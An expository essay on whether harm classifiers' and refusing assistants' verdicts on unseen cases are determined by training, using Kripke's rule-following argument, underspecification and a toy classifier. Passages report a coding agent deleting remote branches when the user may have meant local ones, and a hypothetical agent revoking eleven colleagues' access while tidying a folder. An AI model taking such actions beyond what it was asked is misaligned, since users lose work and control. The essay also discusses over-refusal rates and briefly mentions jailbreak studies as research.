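# Are the verdicts of refusal and harm classifiers on unseen cases fixed by their training?

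## What does it mean for a verdict on an unseen case to be fixed by training?

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a request, a reply or an action as harmful or acceptable. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools, for instance by running commands or moving files) and use the labels to block some traffic. Developers also train the chatbots themselves to refuse some requests, and this refusal behaviour serves much the same purpose. Both kinds of system learn from examples. Developers gather requests, mark which ones the system should turn away, and adjust the model until its outputs mostly match the marks.

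Sooner or later, a user makes a kind of request that never occurred to the people who labeled the training examples. The system still returns a verdict, which is flag or pass for a harm classifier and refuse or comply for an assistant. Perhaps anyone who trained the same kind of model on the same examples would have got the same verdict, and a well-informed person could have predicted it. Or the verdict may be an accident of one particular model, and another model with an equally good test score would have given the opposite verdict. An ordinary test score cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the people who label the test already have each case in front of them and can easily agree with a verdict they would never have predicted.

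### From labelled examples to a verdict

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a compact design that Anthropic uses as part of its defence against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training set is a list of exchanges between a user and an assistant. Each exchange x carries a label y, which is 1 if the exchange contains harmful content that calls for refusal and 0 if it does not. The assistant's own network produces a long list of numbers, ψ(x), as a by-product of processing the exchange. The classifier multiplies those numbers by learned weights W, adds a learned constant b, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function σ:

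$$s(x) = \sigma\left(W^\top \psi(x) + b\right)$$

The result is the score, an estimate of the probability that the right label is 1. Training changes W and b in small steps, so that s(x) goes up on the exchanges labelled 1 and down on the others. Larger classifiers replace this one line of arithmetic with a whole language model, but the logic is the same. The formula doesn't restrict x to the kinds of exchange on the list, so it also gives a score to a sonnet or a tax return.

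To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold τ, and the classifier flags x when s(x) is at or above it. For their larger classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues chose τ by counting false alarms, setting it so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. When they later put a lightweight screening model in front of a more compute-intensive one, they set the screener's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collection, and about a tenth of all traffic then went on to the second model. So the threshold depends on how many false alarms or misses the developer will accept. If the developer moves it, the verdict on a case with a score near it can change without any retraining.

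People and language models produce the labels that these classifiers are trained on. In the earlier version of the Anthropic system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model wrote both the harmful and the harmless training examples from a written list of categories. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of harm classifiers trained on more than 1.19 million examples under a policy of nine harm categories. People labelled some of the examples. Several language models voted on the rest, and the Qwen Team checked the votes against a small set that people had labelled. When the team doubled the share of safe examples without changing the policy, the resulting model was more permissive, and some borderline test cases changed from unsafe to safe.

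### Refusal as a classifier inside the assistant

An assistant's refusals result from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of general text. The small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) were each pretrained on 100 billion tokens. Safety training is part of a later stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant. The usual methods are fine-tuning on sample conversations, followed by reinforcement learning or a related technique that favours the replies people prefer (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). Some of the sample conversations show the assistant declining a harmful request, and the model learns to do the same.

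Refusal has no threshold and no single score that the developer reads off. The case for treating it as classification anyway rests partly on how developers trained it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes refusal training as treating the safety of a prompt as a binary decision between full compliance and outright refusal. This is a classifier's training target, whatever mechanism the model uses to meet it.

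There is also evidence from inside the models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a simple linear classifier on a model's internal state just before it answered, and the classifier predicted refusals with high accuracy. But the examples of refusal were harmful prompts and the examples of non-refusal were harmless ones, so it may have detected harmful content rather than the decision to refuse. *Safe Transformer* (2026) gives clearer evidence. It built an explicit safety bit into a language model. Forcing the bit to "unsafe" made the model refuse everything. With the bit forced to "safe", the model complied with 95.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that tests for over-refusal (refusing acceptable requests). So an assistant's refusals can be decided by a classifier inside it, though this one misjudged many safe prompts. When the model set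 its own bit, it refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but complied with only 32% of the safe ones, and words like "kill" in programming questions misled it.

The picture of a single boundary between refusing and answering has limits. An assistant samples its replies, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and the natural measure is a refusal rate. Some replies also fall in between. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a refusal that offers alternatives, and what Yuan and colleagues call a safe-completion, which gives general guidance but leaves out the dangerous detail. That makes two boundaries, and for each we can ask what fixes the side a new case falls on.

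### Runs, seeds and three grades of novelty

A training recipe consists of the data, model design, objective and settings that the developer chooses. A training run is one execution of the recipe. Runs of the same recipe can differ because training uses random numbers, which are generated from a starting number called the seed. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the pretraining seed sets the model's initial weights and the order in which it goes through the data, while a separate seed for the later stage sets only the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds have the same recipe in every respect a developer would normally write down.

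Distribution shift is the difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use. An unseen case is one whose wording, topic or action type does not occur in the training data, and these three kinds of novelty differ greatly in degree.

New wording is the mildest way for a case to be unseen. Chang and colleagues use an 8-gram test, which drops every test prompt that shares a run of eight words or word-pieces with the safety data. A prompt can pass that test and still ask for something the safety data cover many times. Even so, wording alone can change a verdict. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, the same question about igniting a pyrotechnic composition in two phrasings. It fully answered the dry technical phrasing and refused the blunter one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces some refusals of harmless requests to innocent phrases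 that happened to accompany harmful ones in the safety data. The wrongly refused requests were close to those phrases in the model's internal representation.

A new topic is a bigger step from the training examples, because the form of the request is familiar but its subject matter has no counterpart among them. The example for this grade is a woman who asks an assistant to write six letters in the voice of her mother, who died in the spring. She plans to send them to her younger brother over the coming year, and she does not mention how old he is or whether he will know who wrote them. Suppose the assistant's safety data include condolence letters, wedding speeches for other people to deliver and role-play as historical figures, all marked comply, and messages that pose as a relative to get money, marked refuse. They include nothing about the dead writing to the living. A sensible person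 could defend complying, because families grieve in odd ways, ghostwriting is ordinary, and the sister knows her brother better than any software company does, or refusing, because the brother might be a grieving boy who would believe the letters were real.

With a new action type, the system has to pass or flag something an agent is about to do, rather than a request, and no training example contains an action of that kind. Classifiers of actions are already in everyday use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. It checks riskier actions before they run and gives a yes-or-no verdict on blocking them, with a slower second check of anything it flags. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that this is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an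 agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a code project). The agent matched a pattern and issued a command to delete the remote copies, when the user may have meant only the local ones.

The running example of a new action type resembles that incident. A user asks an agent to clean up a project's shared folder. The agent removes duplicates, sorts the drafts by date, and then revokes the access of all eleven of the user's colleagues. Suppose that the harm classifier watching this agent was trained on labelled examples in which deleting other people's files and sending mass emails are flagged, while renaming folders and clearing the agent's own temporary files pass. None of the examples involve changes to access. The action might deserve a pass because the project may be over, forgotten access lists are a common source of leaks, and the user can restore everyone's access in a minute.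 It might deserve a flag because some of the eleven may be in the middle of something, and "clean up" gives the agent only weak authority to lock people out.

### Five senses of "fixed"

Suppose the assistant refuses the letters and the classifier flags the folder action. Whether training fixed those verdicts depends on what we hold constant.

Once training is finished, a harm classifier's weights determine a score for every possible input, and a set threshold turns that score into a verdict. An assistant's weights determine only a probability distribution over replies, so its verdict on the same prompt can vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four finished models, twenty times each, varying the temperature and the sampling seed. The temperature sets how random the choice of words in a reply is, and the sampling seed, which is unrelated to the training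 seed, determines the outcome of that random choice. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels across runs. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen acknowledges that some of this variation was noise in the model that graded the replies.

Much of the rest probably comes from the servers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the lab's fix produced identical outputs in 1,000 repetitions on one model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. A developer who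 accepts the slowdown can therefore run an assistant whose weights fix every word of its output.

Replaying a training run exactly, with the same recipe, seed and arithmetic, would produce the same weights and so the same verdicts, but the arithmetic is hard to reproduce. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run designed for outsiders to audit, distinguishes determinism (the same machine returns the same result each time) from bitwise reproducibility (different machines return the same result to the last bit). Ordinary training often lacks bitwise reproducibility because a graphics chip and a processor, or two types of graphics chip, split up and round the same sum differently, and these tiny differences grow. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same seed, code, data and starting weights. In terms of which attacks got past their refusals, the new models were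 only slightly more similar to the original than models trained from a different seed were. The full run therefore does fix a verdict, but only if the run includes the way particular chips round numbers.

A verdict is fixed by the recipe and data alone if every run, or nearly every run, would return it whatever the seed and hardware. This is not guaranteed, because one recipe can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but differ elsewhere, which is called underspecification. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety recipes on the same 8-billion-parameter base model. At matching points in training, the over-refusal rate on XSTest differed between seeds by as much as 0.080. If the test used all 250 of XSTest's safe prompts, a gap of 0.080 means that at least 20 prompts got different verdicts from the two seeds. The true number could be much larger,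 because prompts refused only by one seed offset prompts refused only by the other when the rates are compared.

A verdict might also be fixed in the sense that the policy's concepts determine which verdict is correct, whatever any model does. One might hold that concepts such as deception, impersonation or damage to shared property, properly understood, already cover the new case. This is plausible for the folder action, which looks like a clear instance of changing a shared resource that the agent did not create. Anthropic's default rules for its coding agent instruct the classifier to block such changes. It is not plausible for the letters. The nearest heading in the Qwen3Guard policy is "unethical acts", which covers any immoral or unethical content, so someone must still decide whether the letters are unethical. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for concepts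 whose past use leaves an unforeseen case undecided. Even when the concepts do determine the correct verdict, the model can get it wrong on every run.

Last, a verdict may be foreseeable, meaning that someone who knew the recipe and had read the data could have predicted it before the case appeared. Foreseeability comes in degrees, and training the model and checking its verdict doesn't count. Larsen found that a simple statistical model, given only surface features of a prompt such as word count and the number of alarming words, could distinguish prompts on which an assistant wavers from those on which it holds steady, with an AUC of 0.73 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is a limited kind of foresight, because the model predicted wavering rather than the verdict itself, and the result came from studying a finished assistant's replies instead of its training.

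A verdict can easily be fixed in one sense but not in another. The invented figures below show how the two running cases might turn out if each developer ran the training recipe a hundred times.

| Fixed by | The letters | The folder |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Nearly: the deployed assistant refuses in 19 replies out of 20 | Yes: score 0.58 against a threshold of 0.50, so a flag every time |
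| Full run, with seed and hardware | Yes, up to the same sampling | Yes |
| Recipe and data alone | Yes: 97 runs of 100 usually refuse | No: 54 runs of 100 flag |
| The policy's concepts | No: people who accept the policy still disagree | Only if the policy has a rule on shared resources |
| Foresight | No: readers of the data mostly bet on compliance | No |

In this example, a second training run with the same recipe would have been nearly as likely to pass the folder action as to flag it. The folder verdict still looks like the more solid of the two to anyone who sees only the deployed system, because the classifier returns the same flag every time. The flag may even be correct under a well-drafted policy. Adding a rule on shared resources to the policy document would settle which verdict is right, but it would not change the weights of a classifier that learned only from examples.

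The letters are the opposite case. The deployed assistant's verdicts on them vary a little, but almost every training run leans the same way. The training recipe therefore fixed the verdict, though nobody knew it. People who read the data probably failed to predict it because they noticed the condolence letters and the role-play, whereas the models had generalized from the scam messages, which are also written in a relative's voice.

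### The flag share

The recipe sense needs a number. Write r for a run of a given recipe, $s_r$ for the scoring function it produces and $\tau_r$ for its threshold. The flag share of a case x is the proportion of runs that would flag it:

$$q(x) = \Pr_r\left[\, s_r(x) \ge \tau_r \,\right]$$

The probability q(x) is taken over seeds and hardware effects, with the recipe held constant. A verdict is settled when q(x) is near 0 or 1 and unsettled when it lies well between. In the invented figures above, q is 0.97 for the letters and 0.54 for the folder. Changing the recipe can change q, and the Qwen Team's experiment with extra safe examples illustrates that even an ordinary change can be enough.

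For an assistant, each training run has its own refusal rate on x, $p_r(x)$, and a run counts as refusing when $p_r(x)$ is above one half. Averaging the refusal rates across runs instead would hide the difference between two situations. If half the runs always refuse and half never do, the average is 0.5 and the verdict depends on which run the developer shipped. If every run refuses with probability 0.6, the average is similar, but the runs all agree, so q is 1, and the variation is between replies from the same model. Sampling the deployed model repeatedly would reveal the variation in the second situation but not the disagreement between runs in the first.

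Independent training runs can disagree noticeably even when q is close to 0 or 1. Two runs agree on x with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is about 0.91 when q is 0.95 and 0.58 when q is 0.7. Estimating q precisely takes many training runs, because each run gives only one observation. If ten runs all flag x, q could still be as low as 0.74 at the usual 95% confidence level.

Only two of the five senses leave much to argue about as a matter of fact. It follows from how computers work that weights fix scores and that a perfect replay of a run would give the same weights, so the only difficulty there is the engineering work of removing stray randomness. People do dispute whether a policy's concepts cover a case, but the answer affects which verdict is right, not which one a model will return. The recipe sense is an empirical claim that people often take for granted. Chang and colleagues observe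 that studies of jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals) test a single finished model and treat its weak points as a property of the data and the safety training. Treating them that way is sound only if q is near 0 or 1 for the prompts in question.

A developer, regulator or user needs to foresee a verdict before the case arrives, and q limits how well anyone can do so. Even a forecaster with unlimited skill who has the recipe and the data, but no access to the particular run, can do no better than guess the verdict most runs return, which is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). For the folder that is 54%, so nobody could reliably foresee the verdict, however closely they studied the training data. For the letters it is 97%, but the imagined readers were still wrong, because a high ceiling doesn't guarantee that anyone can reach it. To reach it, someone would have to work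 out from the examples alone how a model will classify a case that none of them resembles.

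## Can a finite set of labelled examples settle a new case?

No finite set of labelled examples can settle a new case by itself, because many rules fit the same examples and some of those rules disagree about the new case. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke gave the best-known demonstrations of this, Goodman for predictions and Kripke for the meanings of words.

### Grue and quus

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so it seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a rival colour word, "grue". In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives, an object is grue if it is green before some specified time t and blue thereafter. If t is a hundred years from now, every emerald examined to date fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", and the two hypotheses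 disagree only about emeralds after t. We must therefore expect green for some reason other than a better fit with the observations.

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) draws an argument about rules from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary, since everyone's sums stop somewhere.) She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer that fits her past use of "plus" is 5, because what she meant by the word all along was "quus":

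$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done agrees with this function. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and disputes only which function she meant by "plus". He grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists ten sorts of fact that the sceptic considers and rejects, including explicit instructions. She might say that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", a deviant reading of that word. She has used each word of the instruction only finitely many times, too.

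### A rival rule for harm

The same construction works on the classifier that watches the folder-tidying agent. None of its invented training examples involves a change to access. Let h be the rule that the developers had in mind, which gives 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, and suppose that h flags the removal of the eleven colleagues. Let S be the set of actions that change who can open a shared folder. The rival rule, which Kripke might have called "quarmful", is

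$$h^*(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } x \notin S \\ 1 - h(x) & \text{if } x \in S \end{cases}$$

No training example lies in S, so h* and h agree on every training example. They also score the same on any held-out test drawn from the same collection. But h flags the folder action and h* passes it.

More labelled examples rule out some rival rules, but never all of them. One labelled case of revoked access to a shared folder would refute h*, but not a rule that departs from h only for shared calendars, or only when the agent locks out more than ten people. Suppose the examples leave out k kinds of action, and that a rule gives one of two verdicts for each kind. Then $2^k$ rules match every label, which is 1,024 rules if k is ten. Adding a labelled example of one of those kinds halves the number. Only one rule remains once the examples cover every kind of action, and nobody can list in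 advance every kind of thing an agent might do.

The labels therefore do not entail a verdict on the folder action. Anyone who claims that the training data settled it is relying on something besides the labels, such as the design of the learner or a sense of which actions are alike.

For any untouched kind, half of the 1,024 rules flag it and half pass it, but the two verdicts need not be equally likely, because their probabilities also depend on how readily the learner arrives at each rule. Kripke called the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild", and children who learn to add do not end up saying 5. The argument is compatible with any flag share from 0 to 1. The labelled examples are only one part of a training recipe, so the full recipe can fix a verdict that the examples leave open, as it does for the letters.

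Several replies to Kripke's sceptic bear on two separate questions about a classifier. The factual question is what it will output on the folder action, and the normative question is what it ought to output, given what "harmful" means to the people who use the word. An engineer can answer the factual question by running the classifier, but that doesn't show what it ought to output.

### Dispositions

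The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would shatter if someone did. Likewise, a person means plus by "plus" if she would give the sum whenever someone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three problems with this reply. Some numbers are too large for any brain to handle, so a person has no dispositions about them, and a quus-like function might differ from addition only there. People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and on this account she has correctly computed a different function. Lastly, the account describes only what a person would say, but meaning bears on what she should say.

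The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied to the problem of large numbers that a glass on Earth also has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, though nobody will ever take it there. Paul Boghossian objected that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass, while a person who could add numbers of any size might need a brain as big as the universe. This dispute hardly matters for a harm classifier, because it accepts only inputs up to a maximum length and its finished weights fix a score for all of them. Its disposition to score a new case a certain way therefore exists before it receives that case.

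So dispositions answer the question of fact for a finished model, though not for the next run on the same examples.

A classifier's dispositions are a poor guide to what its verdicts should be, mainly because of the problem of mistakes. If "harmful" means, for a classifier, whatever it flags, the classifier can never be wrong. The *Safe Transformer* model, which made errors on programming questions containing words like "kill", would simply have had an unusual concept of harm. For speakers, Jared Warren proposed counting only their dispositions in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. A developer could likewise set aside a model's behaviour under jailbreaks. But answering programming questions is a normal condition for a model, so this would not exclude its errors on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also casts doubt on whether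 anyone can describe conditions that guarantee correct answers without first assuming what the speaker means.

### Natural kinds and natural properties

W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected Goodman's puzzle to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". Green things strike people as alike in a way that grue things don't. He argued that learning requires a prior standard of similarity (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*). An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, and an animal for which all stimuli were equally alike could never acquire a habit. Likewise, unless a classifier's network already places some actions nearer to each other than others, training it on examples of deleting files can have no particular consequence for how it classifies revoking access.

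Quine's reply is that someone who knew a learner's sense of similarity could predict how it would continue. This doesn't settle whether that sense of similarity deserves trust. For people, Quine argued that natural selection fitted the animal sense of similarity to the regularities of nature, and that theoretical science later supplies more dependable standards (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi similarly describes scientists revising their categories until they match real divisions in nature.

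Harm fits this picture only in part. A toxicologist can discover that a compound is a poison, and a classifier that misjudged it would be wrong about nature, but no laboratory test can show whether writing letters in a dead mother's voice is an "unethical act". Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sided with Goodman and held that there are only relevant kinds, some of which people devise for a new purpose. The categories in a content policy look like kinds of that sort. What belongs in them depends on the purpose, and people have not evolved a special instinct for it.

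David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's sense of similarity. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of being negatively charged, which is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis thought that every set of possible objects has a corresponding property, so grue and quarmful both name real properties. But on his view, when a word's past use fits several candidate meanings, the word refers to the most natural of them. Lewis calls quadding "worse by a disjunction", and the same is true of h*.

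At most, a preference for natural properties settles which rule a word picks out, and so which verdicts are correct. It doesn't predict what any model will do. Boghossian doubted that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Harm raises a further difficulty because the rules people want are full of disjunctions. The Qwen Team's policy is a list of nine categories, and a sensible policy for agents might block changes to shared access except where the user owns the folder and the project has ended. Such an exception would be suspicious in the definition of an arithmetic function, but it is ordinary in a rulebook. A preference for natural properties would therefore count against some of the exceptions that developers mean to include.

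### Simplicity and other biases

Another possible answer is that plus is simpler than quus, and learners favour simple rules. Kripke rejected this as an account of meaning because a person who means plus just knows what she means, without comparing hypotheses about her own past. His objection has little force for classifiers, which don't need to know what they mean. A learner that favours simple rules will return the simple rule's verdict whether or not it could justify that verdict.

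A bias therefore answers the question of fact if the learner really has it, and checking this requires looking at how training picks one continuation. Which rules count as simple also depends on the vocabulary. Goodman pointed out that people whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green thereafter) would have to mention t to define "green". The features that a classifier's network has already learned act as its basic vocabulary. If one of them responds to "this affects other people's work", a rule that covers both deletion and revoked access is simple for that network. A network without such a feature might need two rules.

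Simplicity doesn't determine which rule a classifier should follow. For example, "Flag anything that affects another person" is simpler than any workable account of harm, but it would block a birthday email.

### Correction by a community

Kripke's own answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, does not rely on a fact inside the speaker. Other people may properly say that Jones means plus if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases and his mistakes are not bizarre. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the need for other people with a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since birth and cannot be mistaken, because whatever seems right to him is right. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) makes the general point that a rule has force only within a practice in which people learn it, apply it and correct one another.

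Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too. Even if everyone agrees on every sum that anyone will ever do, their answers still fit a function that differs from addition on other sums. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, then whatever seems right to the community is also right.

With harm, disagreement is a bigger problem than the limited number of examples. Kripke's picture starts from people who respond alike, and practically everyone answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. People who accept the same policy still disagree about the letters, so an assistant has no common response to match. The folder action is more promising, because people might well agree about it after thinking it over. On George Wilson's reading of Kripke, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". On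 that view, practice could supply the norm for the folder action, but possibly only after an agent had already locked someone's colleagues out.

Community practice does not settle the question of fact. Users can complain, and the developer can relabel the case and retrain, but until then the weights return the same score. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, make the related point that a community holds a speaker to a rule through ongoing practice, whereas a model is tested only against a benchmark, an unchanging record of judgments about a fixed set of cases.

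### Addition beyond the trained lengths

Barman, Naim and Asher apply Kripke's argument to the evaluation of language models, with the training data in place of the speaker's finite history. They conclude that success on held-out examples, or on any finite set of examples less like the training data, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. They think a learner also needs abstraction, which turns a particular case into a function of variables, and recursion, which applies a finite procedure repeatedly to cases of any size.

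One test of abstraction used ten models and 214 pairs of school maths problems. In one pair, the first problem concerns a woman who sells the eggs she doesn't eat or bake with, and the second concerns a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Both have the solution (a − b − c)d. A model had to write the formula for the first problem and then use its own formula on the second. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the second problems directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but they scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their formulas. When the largest quantity had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B scored only 43.5% with its formula. It scored only 45.3% on the same values without the formula, so most of that drop probably reflects trouble with long arithmetic.

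In a test that bears more directly on verdicts, Barman and colleagues gave the ten models 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, along with the exact rule for answering each one, and checked the working as well as the answer. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% of its responses combined a correct answer with sound working. In their recursion test, the prompt spelled out a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. On 55,900 + 40,560, its working led to 100,000, but it then gave the right answer, 96,460. It got 39 of 100 35-digit sums right.

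The collapse in accuracy on addition comes from a separate experiment on six models, most of which are not among the ten. Barman and colleagues trained each model on 50,000 sums up to a certain length, then tested it on longer sums. The table gives the share of sums that some of these six models got exactly right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
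|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Barman and colleagues overstate the connection when they present the collapse as what the plus/quus problem predicts. Kripke's argument leaves every continuation open, including the correct one, and it applies equally to a model that adds perfectly at every length anyone has tried. The models may also have failed because they could not represent long numerals, rather than because they could not add. The researchers acknowledge that longer sums test both abilities and that their experiments do not fully separate them. Better tests of abstraction and recursion would not answer Kripke's argument either, because a model that passes them has still passed only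 finitely many tests.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of column markers, which tell the model which digits line up. The markers include no instructions for carrying and no sums longer than those in training, yet accuracy on the longest sums rose from zero to about a third. Changing the learner altered how it generalised from much the same evidence, and Barman and colleagues conclude that this bias is mostly responsible for the result.

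### From sums to harm

Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic because the correct extension of the rule does not depend on anyone's judgment, and they do not claim that their results measure failures in natural language generally. A longer sum repeats the same operation, whereas revoking access is not a longer version of deleting files. But some shifts in harm do resemble added length, as when a scam that appears in the safety data as a single message is spread over forty. A developer could test for a collapse there by keeping the scam the same and lengthening the conversation.

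Arithmetic probably exaggerates how brittle a harm classifier would be. One wrong digit spoils a 30-digit sum, but a classifier's score only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, and rough resemblance to the training examples may be enough for that. The geometry results suggest, however, that a classifier's failures could be harder to notice. A model that has lost the rule for addition scores close to zero, so its failure is obvious. A classifier that can't judge a new kind of action can still score well by giving every case the same verdict. If 95 in 100 actions of that kind are harmless, a classifier that passes all of them scores 95%.

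The most important difference is that arithmetic has an answer key. Anyone with a calculator can show that a model got a 33-digit sum wrong. For the folder action, a policy with a rule on shared resources could serve the same purpose. The letters have no such check, and "unethical" may have open texture. The assistant will still refuse or comply, and the learner's biases will help determine which, just as they do in arithmetic. But anyone who included the letters in a benchmark would have to give them one label or the other, and the score would then partly measure agreement with whoever chose the label.

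## What decides the verdict where the training data do not?

The folder classifier's labelled examples are compatible with either verdict on the folder action, but the trained classifier returns only one. Something else in the training recipe or the run must decide which. A classifier with two weights and two training examples can show how this happens.

### Two weights and two examples

Describe every request by two numbers. The subject number, x₁, is 1 if the request mentions a dangerous subject and −1 if it doesn't. The intent number, x₂, is 1 if the asker means harm and −1 if not. (A real classifier would have to work out intent from the text.) The training set contains a would-be poisoner asking for a fatal dose, which is (1, 1) with the label harmful, and a cook asking how long to boil lentils, which is (−1, −1) with the label harmless. The classifier computes

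$$s(x) = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

and flags a request when s(x) is at least 0.5, which happens when the total inside the brackets is zero or more. The poisoner's total is w₁ + w₂ and the cook's is −(w₁ + w₂), so the classifier gets both right whenever w₁ + w₂ is above zero. Now a nurse asks how much paracetamol is dangerous. Her request is (1, −1), and its total is w₁ − w₂. The training examples constrain the sum of the weights, but the nurse's verdict depends on their difference.

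The small steps of training follow a rule called gradient descent. For a request x with label y, one step of size η is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y - s(x))\,x$$

For the poisoner, y is 1 and s(x) is below 1, so the step adds the same positive amount to both weights. For the cook, y − s(x) is negative and both features are −1, so the signs cancel and both weights again increase by the same amount. Each step therefore increases the sum of the weights without changing their difference. Suppose two runs start from weights of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), and each continues until its weights add up to 6. The table adds a fourth request, from a man who says he wants to hurt his ex-wife and asks only when her office closes.

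| Request | x₁, x₂ | Run from (0.3, 0.1), ending at (3.1, 2.9) | Run from (0.1, 0.3), ending at (2.9, 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner (in training) | 1, 1 | 0.998, flag | 0.998, flag |
| Cook (in training) | −1, −1 | 0.002, pass | 0.002, pass |
| Nurse | 1, −1 | 0.55, flag | 0.45, pass |
| Ex-husband | −1, 1 | 0.45, pass | 0.55, flag |

The two runs have the same error at every step, and no test with more poisoners and cooks could distinguish them. One run gets both new requests wrong and the other gets both right, purely because their starting weights differ. If the seed draws the two starting weights independently from the same distribution, the nurse's flag share q is 0.5.

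Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and so shrinks the difference between the weights by the same fraction. At 1% a step, a difference of 0.2 falls to 0.073 after 100 steps and to 0.0013 after 500, but it never changes sign. The nurse's score therefore moves towards 0.5 without crossing it, and the starting weights still decide her verdict.

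Moving the threshold has more effect. At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier flags the nurse whenever w₁ − w₂ is above about −0.41, so both runs in the table flag her. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero, the share of runs that flag her rises from 0.5 to about 0.998. A developer who lowered the threshold to catch more poisoners would also settle the nurse's verdict, even without considering nurses.

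One labelled example also decides the verdict. If the nurse's request is labelled harmless, a training step of size 0.5 takes the first run's difference from 0.2 to −0.35. Later steps lower it further, so every run ends up passing her request, wherever it started. Every run also ends up flagging the ex-husband's request, which has no label, because his total is always the negative of hers.

### Underspecification

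D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general account of this problem. Write F for all the functions that a model design can express, P for the distribution that the training data come from, and R(f) for the average error of a function f on new cases from P. The near-best functions are

$$F^* = \{\, f \in F : R(f) \le \min_{g \in F} R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

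for some small ε. A recipe is underspecified if it could return many different members of F\*. This does no harm while new cases keep coming from P. On cases from elsewhere, the members of F\* can differ sharply, and a test score on P gives no way to choose between them.

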